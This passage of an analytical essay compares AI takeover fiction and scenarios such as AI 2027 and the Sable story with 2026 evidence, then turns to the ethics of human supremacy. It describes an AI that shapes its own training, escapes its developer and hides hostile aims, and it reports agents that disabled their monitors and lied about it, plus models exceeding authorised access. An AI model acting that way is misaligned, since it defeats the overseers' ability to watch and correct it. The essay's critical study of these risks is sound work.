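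If two members changed their minds, one ending would turn into the other, but the slowdown also depends on the safety research succeeding within a few months. Kokotajlo's team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in charge from the same starting point. They don't recommend either course as a plan.

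### Two methods of writing a takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly predicted several developments, including American controls on chip exports. For *AI 2027*, his team extrapolated trends in computing power and test scores, and built separate models of how soon AI would automate programming and how fast it would improve afterwards. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, companies and AIs, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

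Yudkowsky and Soares make a general argument and then illustrate it with a story. They argue that companies can't choose what an AI ends up wanting, because they grow it by training and don't design it piece by piece. In their view, whatever the AI wants, keeping people alive and happy is unlikely to be the best way to get it, and an AI much cleverer than people would win a conflict with them.

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which has a long-term memory, does much of its thinking in a form people can't read, and gets cleverer the more computers it runs on. One night Galvanic runs Sable on all its computers at once to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable realises it would get more of what it wants if Galvanic didn't control it. It knows the company will train it further on that night's work, so it shapes its thoughts to influence how the training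 changes it.

Galvanic finds nothing wrong and rents Sable out to other businesses. Some copies begin to cooperate in secret, and Sable gets itself running outside the company's control. It acquires money and human helpers, many of whom don't know who they work for, and it hinders rival AI projects. Later it causes an epidemic. The survivors need AI to find treatments and to do the work of the dead, so they give Sable more computers and robots. Sable becomes vastly more intelligent and no longer needs people, who die as it converts the planet to its own purposes.

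In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that events won't happen this way. They distinguish hard predictions, such as the route an AI would take, from easy ones, such as who would win. They compare this to playing against the best chess program. A player can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but they can safely predict that they will lose.

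Yudkowsky tries to avoid the mistake he described in 2007, treating fiction as evidence, by making a general argument that doesn't depend on the story. If that argument is right, a reader could skip the story and lose only vividness. But the chess comparison is weaker than it looks. Both players start with the same pieces, and we know from thousands of games that the program wins. A grandmaster can beat the program if it starts without its queen. An AI would start with whatever computers, money and access people had given it, and nobody has ever observed such a contest.

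Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it assumes a sudden leap in AI ability without properly defending that assumption. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that their argument also works if AI improves gradually. It does, but its conclusion is then less certain, because gradual progress would let people practise on weaker AIs and learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some AI must still be the first one strong enough to take over, and that people get no second attempt if their methods fail on that one. The two sides disagree about how much the practice would help, and a story can't settle that question.

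### The timeline model

The best-known technical criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its dates. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures how long people need for the programming tasks that AI can complete. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Kokotajlo's team extended the trend, and in one version of their model each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

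In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which pointed out what this assumption does. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Adding them all up gives

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

After 40 months the AI can do tasks of infinite length, whether it started with tasks of an hour or a millisecond. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption and little on measurements of current AI. Titotal also showed that a graph the team had published didn't match their own model.

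In response to the criticism, the team made changes in July 2025 that pushed the model's middle estimate back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced the faulty graph. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear what horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. The team also started using other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money it earns.

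The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. When the scenario came out, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Eli Lifland's median estimate for a superhuman programmer was 2030. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automated programming was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he moved it to the middle of 2028 in April 2026, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than he expected. The team deserves credit for publishing these changes, which are large enough to show that the scenario's timing is not reliable to the month.

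### Precise numbers and stacked assumptions

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) quotes two critics of the scenario. The linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science."

Nobody can know that 300,000 copies of Agent-4 will run at 50 times human speed in September 2027, and such exact figures make a guess look like a measurement. Kokotajlo's team defend the figures on the grounds that they allow the forecast to be proved wrong. In an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that a vaguer story would be more likely to be true, but thinks it useful to work out specific possibilities even when each is improbable. The team also warns that the scenario's forecasts are much less reliable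 after 2026. During 2027, the AIs in the scenario go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything. The team thinks this could happen about five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

That range matters to the plot because a committee with five years could wait for better evidence, and an election or two might change its members.

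The race ending also needs many things to go wrong together: AI has to automate research, stop reasoning in a form people can read, acquire hostile aims and hide them well enough to leave room for doubt, and the committee has to make the wrong choice. As with any long plot, the whole sequence is unlikely. The team replies that they explored many other branches and aren't attached to this one. They offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

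The most doubtful step is probably Agent-4's hostility, because an AI's goals can't be extrapolated from a trend the way computing power and test scores can. The team admits that researchers disagree about what goals an AI would have and that it chose one hypothesis to be concrete. It also says that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be more hopeful.

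### The forecast against events

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. The team also admitted in a comment that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It had written the scenario before a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were faster.

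By late 2026 the scenario looked more accurate. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* found it largely right about AI companies' revenue, their spending on data centres, AI's electricity use, and its skill at coding and hacking, but much less accurate about society, the economy and regulation. Until a few weeks earlier, Johannes Haus, a consultant who has divided the scenario into 66 testable claims, had estimated that real progress was at about 70% of the predicted pace.

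| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue, data-centre spending and electricity use | Largely right |
| Coding and hacking ability | Largely right, with hacking possibly ahead |
| AI speeding up AI research | Late in 2025, probably ahead by autumn 2026 |
| Effects on society, the economy and regulation | Mostly wrong |
| A superhuman programmer in March 2027 | Not yet due |
| A hostile Agent-4 in September 2027, and both endings | Not yet due |

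The evidence that research has sped up comes mainly from METR. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave METR's researchers internal data for about 11 weeks and let them interview about 15 employees. In November they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

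These figures are uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

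Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of progress takes more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which AI hasn't sped up, so better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments follows its earlier trend, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises the figure to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's estimate, though the model is very simple and programmers have misjudged their own speed before.

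Kokotajlo's team changed its mind within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario. The exact lead is doubtful, and a rough comparison puts it nearer two months. The scenario's multiplier of 3 for January 2027 applies only to better methods, which account for about half of progress in the scenario, so overall progress doubles. The team now expects AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development.

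The same news counted against the team's newer model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The original story was closer to events than the more careful forecast that replaced it, though that may have been luck.

None of this tests the takeover itself. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and a model can get faster at AI research without becoming treacherous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, while finding it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accurate predictions so far make the later ones about speed more believable, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an Agent-4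 would try to deceive anyone.

### The four questions

For *AI 2027*:

1. *What does the story assume?* AI automates AI research, training gives it aims that nobody chose, people can't read its reasoning, and neither America nor China will stop first.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* Very probably, once Agent-4 designs its own successor and also runs the company's security. It would not if the committee took Agent-4 out of use in time and built a replacement that people could check.
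3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The whistleblower and the narrow vote make the decision dramatic. The biological weapons come more than two years after people have lost control.
4. *What survives if the details change?* With a slower pace and different companies, a firm that is afraid of its rivals still has a reason to let an AI it doesn't understand build the next one.

For the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

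1. *What does the story assume?* An AI acquires aims its makers didn't intend, becomes clever enough to hide them, and gets a copy of itself out of the company's control.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* It does if Sable can outwit everyone who might notice it before it has much power. It would not if Galvanic could read what Sable was thinking on the night of the mathematics problems.
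3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The mathematics and the epidemic do. Sable could form its plan during any long task, and people might come to depend on it simply because it was cheap.
4. *What survives if the details change?* The general argument does, since it never depended on Sable. A reader who thinks that companies can learn to choose an AI's aims will reject the ending whatever route the AI takes.

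## What the stories have in common and where they differ

Sable takes power by stealth, Colossus by threats, and the humanoids by offering a free trial. The table compares these takeovers with eight others. A "no" under "feelings" means the method would work even if the machine felt nothing, whether or not the machine in the story has feelings.

| Story | Who hands over control, and why | Feelings or consciousness needed? | How fast people lose control | Warning | Can people reverse it? | What becomes of people |
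|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | Owners, because competitors would ruin them | No | Over generations | Yes, the scholar's treatise | Yes, at the price of a civil war | They would live like farm animals if nobody acted |
| *R.U.R.* | Factories and governments, for cheap workers and soldiers | No, though some robots hate people | Years of handover, then a sudden revolt | Yes, many signs | No | All but one die |
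| *The Matrix* and "The Second Renaissance" | Nobody; the machines win a war | No, only a goal that being scrapped would frustrate | During the war | Yes, the robot's trial and the protests | Not by the end of the first film | Captivity in a simulation |
| "With Folded Hands" | The inventor, to prevent war, and households, for comfort | No | Within days in Two Rivers | Only the inventor's, too late | No | They are safe and have nothing to do |
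| "The Evitable Conflict" | The world's leaders, for peace and prosperity | No | Gradually | None | Probably not, since critics lose their influence | They prosper without the final say |
| *Colossus* | Two governments, to deter an attack | No | In one morning | Yes, Forbin's misgivings | Not in the first novel | They live in peace under threat |
| *Terminator 2* | The US government, because automated bombers did well | No, only a goal that shutdown would frustrate | 25 days after Skynet goes online | Very little | Yes, after a long war | Many die, and the rest live in ruins |
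| *The Invincible* | Nobody; the builders are dead | No, and no intelligence either | Over millions of years | None | No, but people can leave | The crew withdraws |
| The Berserker stories | The builders, to win a war | No | On release | None for most victims | No, people can only fight or hide | Death, or service for a few |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A company and a committee, for fear of China | No | During 2027 | Yes, a leaked memo | Only until about the end of 2027 | Great wealth, then death in 2030 |
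| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Nobody at first; Sable escapes, and people later come to depend on it | No | It starts in one night | None that the company notices | No | They die |

### Handover, hatred and warning

In seven of the eleven cases, people give up control willingly, mostly for good reasons. They want to prevent a nuclear war, run the economy better or get help around the house. The berserkers are an eighth case if releasing a weapon that nobody can call back counts as giving up control, though their victims had no say in it. In the remaining three, the machines win a war, escape or evolve.

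In *Erewhon*, *R.U.R.*, *Colossus* and *AI 2027*, people hand over control willingly but have little choice, because refusing would put them at a disadvantage against a rival. An agreement between the rivals could in principle stop all four takeovers, but the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows how hard that would be, since China's AI still slips out of its government's control. An agreement wouldn't help much in "With Folded Hands" or "The Evitable Conflict", where people accept the machines because life with them looks better.

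Hatred drives the machines' takeover only in *R.U.R.*, and even there a forged order could have had the same effect. Agent Smith hates people too, but long after the machines have won. Most of the machines do need a goal, though the flies of Regis III act without one. A goal here means only what it means for a chess program, which picks moves that lead to checkmate, though nobody supposes that it wants anything.

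In five of the eleven cases, somebody sees the danger in time, although *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto et al., 2022) says that stories about creations going out of control commonly involve events that nobody could foresee. A warning helps only if people can bear the losses that come with acting on it. In *R.U.R.*, *Colossus* and *AI 2027*, the people who could stop would immediately lose their profits, their deterrent or their lead over China, to avoid a harm that might never come. The Erewhonians do stop, but they fight a civil war over it. In "The Second Renaissance", governments act on their fear by attacking the machines, which brings about the defeat they were afraid of.

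People also tend to lose control well before anyone gets hurt. In *AI 2027* the gap is two and a half years, and most people get richer during it. On Wing IV it lasts for years. In *Terminator 2* the attack comes on the day the operators discover they can't switch Skynet off, so the film is a poor guide to how long the gap usually lasts. In most of these stories, someone who waited for the first attack before deciding that a machine was dangerous would be too late.

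Takeovers tend to end better for people when the machine's task involves their welfare. The humanoids have to serve people, Asimov's Machines may not let humanity come to harm, and Colossus has to keep people from fighting, so all three have a reason to keep people around. Sable and the AIs of *AI 2027* have aims that don't involve people, and people die because they are in the way. The speed of a takeover doesn't predict how it ends, since Colossus takes power in a morning and keeps most people alive.

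Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* are exceptions. Skynet's task was to defend people, but it bombed them to avoid being switched off. The machines of *The Matrix* have no task that involves looking after people, so the film gives them another reason to need people, as batteries. The three machines that do keep people alive take away their freedom to decide. A designer who read these stories as advice would write human welfare into the machine's task. That would make extinction less likely, but the designer would then have to worry about domestication.

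### Whether the famous cases are typical

These eleven cases differ so much because they were chosen for variety, so the counts can't show how common any feature is in science fiction as a whole. Many famous fictional machines never take over. doc.surf's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* contrasts HAL with R2-D2, the helpful robot in *Star Wars* (1977), and with the hero of Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008). AI researchers who mention fictional robots in their articles mostly do so in a utopian context.

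The best-known map of the whole territory comes from Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*. They surveyed 300 works, some fictional and some not, and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- *Immortality and inhumanity.* People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity.
- *Ease and obsolescence.* People hope for a life without work and fear becoming redundant.
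- *Gratification and alienation.* People hope that AI will fulfil their desires and fear that they will become redundant to each other.
- *Dominance and uprising.* People hope that AI will give them power over others and fear that it will turn against them.

According to Cave and Dihal, control links each hope about machines to a corresponding fear. A machine that does all the work gives people ease if they can tell it what to do, but makes them obsolete if they can't. This fits the takeover stories well, since many of them begin with somebody getting exactly what they asked for.

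*Colossus* and *Terminator 2* clearly fit the pair of dominance and uprising, and "With Folded Hands" fits ease and obsolescence. *R.U.R.* fits both pairs, because the factories buy robots for ease and the governments buy them for dominance. The other two pairs hardly appear in the eleven cases. The closest example of alienation is the solitary life in Forster's "The Machine Stops", which isn't a takeover story. So takeover stories cover perhaps half of the kinds of hope and fear that people have about AI. Their share of all AI stories could be larger or smaller, because some themes may be far more popular than others.

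Osawa's team compared 115 fictional AI systems on nine characteristics, studying the machines instead of the plots. The team held discussions with 15 experts from Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan and chose seven of them, six critics and a writer, whose specialities included foreign novels, comics and drama. It used statistical methods to group similar systems and find the few dimensions on which they differed most. The team identified four types: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. It mapped all four on two axes, intelligence and humanity.

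Čapek's robots would presumably count as human-like characters and Colossus as an intelligent machine. The computer that runs the city's pumps is infrastructure, the type people would find hardest to do without. Infrastructure is rarely the villain in films, perhaps because it can't chase people. The flies of Regis III would score low on both axes, yet they beat an armed spaceship. A reader who looks for danger only in intelligent or human-like machines would therefore miss both the pump computer and the flies.

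The works in this study were also chosen for diversity, so they can't show which type is most common either. Peiro, Loup and Aroles instead took every film about AI that they could identify in the Internet Movie Database, 113 in all, and analysed them partly by computer. Their list is much less likely to favour famous films, but it leaves out stories that exist only in print, where the stranger machines tend to be.

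All eleven cases come from Europe and North America. Other traditions are at least as old. The *Liezi*, a Chinese Daoist text, has a story about a mechanical singer that misbehaves in front of a king but that its maker can still take apart. The singer winks at the king's concubines, and the king is furious until the craftsman dismantles it and shows him the leather, wood and glue it is made of.

Cave and Dihal later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection on how different cultures picture AI, with chapters on places including Japan, China, Brazil and the Middle East. Nummi's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (2022) looks closely at two recent stories, Fei Dao's "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" and Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy". Xia's story is about loneliness and conversation with machines, so its theme is closer to alienation than to uprising.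 An ancient anecdote and two modern stories are far too few to show that Chinese writers are friendlier to machines.

### The sceptical case

Some sceptics think the stories are a poor guide to real AI, however many traditions they come from. Amanda Gefter argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that tales of AI acquiring a will to survive, grabbing resources and manipulating people reflect their tellers more than they describe the language models behind chatbots.

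Gefter opens with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television in 2024. OpenAI's model GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep robots out, so it hired a person through the website Taskrabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. One of the programme's hosts called this terrifying.

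Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading". The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, had pointed GPT-4 towards Taskrabbit, and a researcher operated the website for it. GPT-4 did write the lie about its eyesight, but people supplied much of the plan. The story frightens audiences mainly because Harari left those people out. Bostrom's good-story bias applies to true stories too, since each retelling tends to drop the dull parts.

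A related complaint is that talk of conscious robots distracts people from what companies and governments already do with AI, such as watching people or scoring them unfairly. This is a fair criticism of the stories as a guide to everything that could go wrong, but a weaker one of any particular route to takeover, which could still be a real danger even if other problems are more urgent.

The argument about the will to survive weakens the stories less than it first appears to, because it doesn't apply to those in which staying switched on is only a means to another goal. Judging by the captcha story, a good test for any report of this kind is to ask who suggested each step.

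### What AI agents did in 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had weakened the monitoring meant to catch them misbehaving. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing software, because of an earlier instruction not to send messages. The other removed its monitor while moving a program, then told the user it had not. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

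Nobody had suggested that these agents should get rid of their monitors, so the cases pass the test that the captcha story failed. They are still poor evidence of a will to survive, because nobody was about to shut the agents down, and OpenAI thinks the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence in trying to finish the job. The false denial is harder to explain that way, though an agent can also misreport its work by mistake. OpenAI has not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring and admits that it has no satisfying explanation.

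Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis of incidents in the summer, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had turned off some of the models' safeguards for these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault resembles the behaviour of Hawking's engineer, on a smaller scale.

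People could still step in when a model built for very long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, this incident is "deviation", the mildest level.

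In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

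The reason the risk is low matters more than the label. A toddler who can't reach the matches is safe for now, but his parents shouldn't conclude that he has learned not to play with them. A couple of weeks later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that safety that depends on inability may not last long.

### Which routes the evidence bears on

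The evidence from 2026 bears most directly on the two scenarios published in 2025. OpenBrain's committee and OpenAI both have to judge signs of misbehaviour in AI that could each have an innocent explanation, though OpenAI has much less at stake. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deals with the kind of escape that Sable makes. It is a pilot assessment of the risk of "rogue deployment", roughly AI agents running outside their developer's control, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report considers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. All three appear in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Companies evidently think these elements of the scenarios are worth checking, but that doesn't show that the scenarios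 are likely.

The incidents also give some support to two older stories. Like HAL, OpenAI's agents undermined their supervisors while carrying out an assignment. The agent that switched off the security alerts resembles Williamson's humanoids because it applied an instruction far more widely than whoever gave it could have meant. But the humanoids knew what their inventor meant, whereas OpenAI's agent may have misunderstood.

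The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents don't bear on the other routes to takeover. Whether a Colossus could take power depends on whether a government gives a computer control of its missiles, and a coding agent's behaviour isn't evidence about that. The flies and the berserkers need machines that can build copies of themselves from raw materials, which is different from copying software. Nothing in the incidents suggests that AI systems resent their work, as Čapek's robots come to do.

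METR's verdict offers the least reassurance about Butler's route. The review concerns AI that pursues the wrong aims, while Butler's machines could take over by being useful, with no misbehaviour for a monitor to catch. The relevant evidence is how much people hand over to machines. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that this and three other items on the list were ordinary business. He is probably right, and a company that lets an AI lead a task still controls the task as long as it can give it to someone else. But it could lose that option, as Butler's shipowner lost the option of going back to sail once he had sold his sailing ships and their crews had found other work.

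## What the stories say about human supremacy

Takeover stories contain at least four arguments about whether humans should be the most powerful beings on Earth. Some writers use our treatment of animals as an argument against human supremacy. Others think we would deserve a revolt, and still others would be glad to see better beings replace us. In his *Dune* novels, Frank Herbert imagines a civilisation that keeps humans in charge by forbidding thinking machines.

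### The reversal argument

Butler predicted that a human would be to a machine what a horse or a dog is to a human. The comparison suggests an argument about rights:

1. Humans may rule and use animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines may one day be more intelligent than humans by a similar margin.
3. Those machines would then have the right to rule and use humans.

Anyone who finds the conclusion outrageous has a reason to doubt the first premise, since the second is only a prediction about technology. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1986) rejects the first premise, asking why being cleverer should entitle humans to exploit other species when it doesn't entitle one person to exploit another. In the version that opens his book *Animal Liberation*, he quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over anyone else.

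Singer proposes equal consideration of interests instead, so a being's suffering counts as much as similar suffering in any other being. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented, but a stone has no interests, so kicking it does it no wrong. Equal consideration doesn't mean identical treatment, since a pig has no use for a vote. On this principle, a machine has a claim to consideration only if it can suffer, however intelligent it is. That claim would equal a person's, but the machine's intelligence would give it no right to rule.

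A meat-eater can escape the reversal argument by changing its first premise. The philosopher Robert Nozick had made the argument with visitors from space instead of machines: if we may eat animals because we are smarter, much smarter visitors may eat us. The philosopher Bernard Williams replied in *The Human Prejudice* that the meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, not how far it falls short of us. Humans would then still understand enough to be protected, however clever the machines became.

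If such a line is high enough to exclude every pig and chimpanzee, it also excludes newborn babies. Singer asks whether a scientist who experiments on animals would use an orphaned human infant at the same level of awareness. If not, he says, the scientist is simply favouring his own species.

Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) offers a more cheerful reply. It argues that superior aliens called Gorgons would not experiment on a moral species like ours. Humans have already thought of a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations, and the Gorgons, being more rational and more moral, would surely think of it too. This argument works because the Gorgons are moral as well as clever, whereas Williamson's humanoids understand people very well and operate on their brains anyway.

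Singer's principle protects people from exploitation, but it doesn't protect human rule. If machines could feel as much as people do, and a company made a hundred billion of them, their interests would outweigh ours in most conflicts because there would be more of them. Someone who wanted people to stay in charge of such a world would need a reason to favour humans for being human.

### Williams's aliens

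Williams thinks we already have a reason to favor humans, because they are more important to us. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are. He doesn't claim that humans are important to the universe, because he thinks nothing is important or unimportant to it.

Singer calls the preference for humans "speciesism", by analogy with racism. Williams thinks the analogy is poor. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or morals of the people they mistreated. But "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any further claim. He concedes that the preference could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

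Williams then imagines aliens arriving on Earth. If they attack, the moral problem is easy. He quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and that he is also in the right to strike it down, because he is defending himself and not his rights.

Kind aliens are a harder case. Williams imagines fair-minded aliens who have a long record of running peaceful societies, but have found that they need to stay in charge of them. They would painlessly remove our prejudices and any customs that cause instability. Asimov's Machines govern in a similar spirit. Williams expects some people to collaborate with the aliens and others to resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", which appeals to loyalty to their species. He thinks we rely on this loyalty all the time and rarely notice it, because no other animal can appeal to loyalty to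 *its* species.

Williams then gives the collaborators a harder case, in which the aliens conclude that life in this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who recognise only impartial principles might have to agree, and if they hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't just another prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

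*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide to remove humanity, but says that we should accept the verdict if one did. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu says people may resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this doesn't address whether *morality* permits them to resist.

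Singer's answer is consistent, but it would be of little use in a real takeover, because people would have to know that the judge was fair. A machine that wanted to get rid of people for bad reasons could make the same argument, more or less as Agent Smith does in *The Matrix*.

Williams shows that loyalty to humanity makes sense, but not how much it should count, and Grau acknowledges that he doesn't try to settle this either. A father may feed his own children first, but he may not steal the neighbours' dinner for them. Loyalty to humanity might likewise justify keeping people in charge of their own affairs without justifying everything they want to do to pigs or machines.

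Williams also observes that many people distrust group loyalty in a dominant group but approve of it, up to a point, in a subordinate one. A takeover would make humans the subordinate group, so a call to "stand up for human beings" that might have sounded like bigotry beforehand might then sound like part of a liberation movement.

It is also unclear who would count as human. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still consider these people human in the everyday sense, and that this is the sense that matters. But if silicon people can be human in that sense, some machines might become human in that sense too. In *R.U.R.*, for example, Alquist calls two robots Adam and Eve.

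### The masters' guilt

Stories of revolt often present the uprising as a judgment on the makers. The argument is that creating a being that can suffer or want freedom, and then forcing it to work, is a terrible wrong, and the people in these stories do just that. MovieJawn's *No fate but what we make* quotes the novelist Annalee Newitz, who asks whether the real monster is the humans who enslaved their equals or the slaves who rose up.

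Stories about robots are closely tied to slavery. Despina Kakoudaki's *Anatomy of a Robot* (2014), a study of artificial people in literature and film, connects them with the history of slavery. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the science fiction podcast Imaginary Worlds, Professor Gregory Hampton argues that stories of robot revolt have more to do with anxieties about slavery than with robots. According to Overland, the robots in early productions of *R.U.R.* differed from their masters only in dress, and they were first given silver skin in New York. Given their country's history, American audiences would have understood the different skin color as a metaphor for slavery.

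Film-makers usually cast white actors as androids. Cave and Dihal argue in "The Whiteness of AI" (2020) that people in the English-speaking West mostly picture intelligent machines as white. Film Cred finds this uncomfortable in stories by white writers, because they give the experience of slavery to characters who look like themselves. Other films depict a slave revolt without sympathy for the rebels. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* gives the example of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), in which a sentient AI throws off its master's control and viewers are clearly meant to cheer for the master.

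Sympathy for the machines has grown, at least on television. In Reactor's *In the Battle of Man vs Machines, Are We the Baddies?* (2017), the novelists Andrew Neil Gray and J. S. Herbison compare the original *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica* with their remakes. The robots in the originals are enemies to defeat, while the remakes show humans torturing machines that clearly appear to suffer. Gray and Herbison suggest that our greatest fear about the Terminator may be that it is right about us.

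A just grievance doesn't justify extermination. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* notes that Čapek's robots annihilate their makers instead of fighting for equality or independence. They also kill the workers they replaced, who never owned a robot and had good reason to wish that nobody had built one. A robot that kills its owner to avoid being scrapped, like B1-66ER in "The Second Renaissance", has a much better defence.

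A defender of the argument can reply that the massacre doesn't excuse the slavery. In 1831 Nat Turner and other enslaved people in Virginia killed more than fifty white people, many of them children. Killing the children was wrong, but it didn't make slavery any less monstrous. This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a revolt is a verdict, because a fair verdict punishes only the guilty.

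The argument also holds only if people can wrong machines. On *Imaginary Worlds*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson says we should embrace robot slaves as long as they aren't self-aware. The journalist Erik Sofge worries that having slaves of any kind would make *us* worse, which could be true even if the robots felt nothing.

Whether machines revolt is a poor test of whether their makers wronged them. Freya, the heroine of Charles Stross's *Saturn's Children* (2008), is an android designed to please humans, who have since died out. If somebody brought them back, she would lose her free will. She could never have rebelled against them, and that makes what they did to her worse. If revolt were the test, a company could avoid blame by building robots that can't rebel.

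### Machines as heirs

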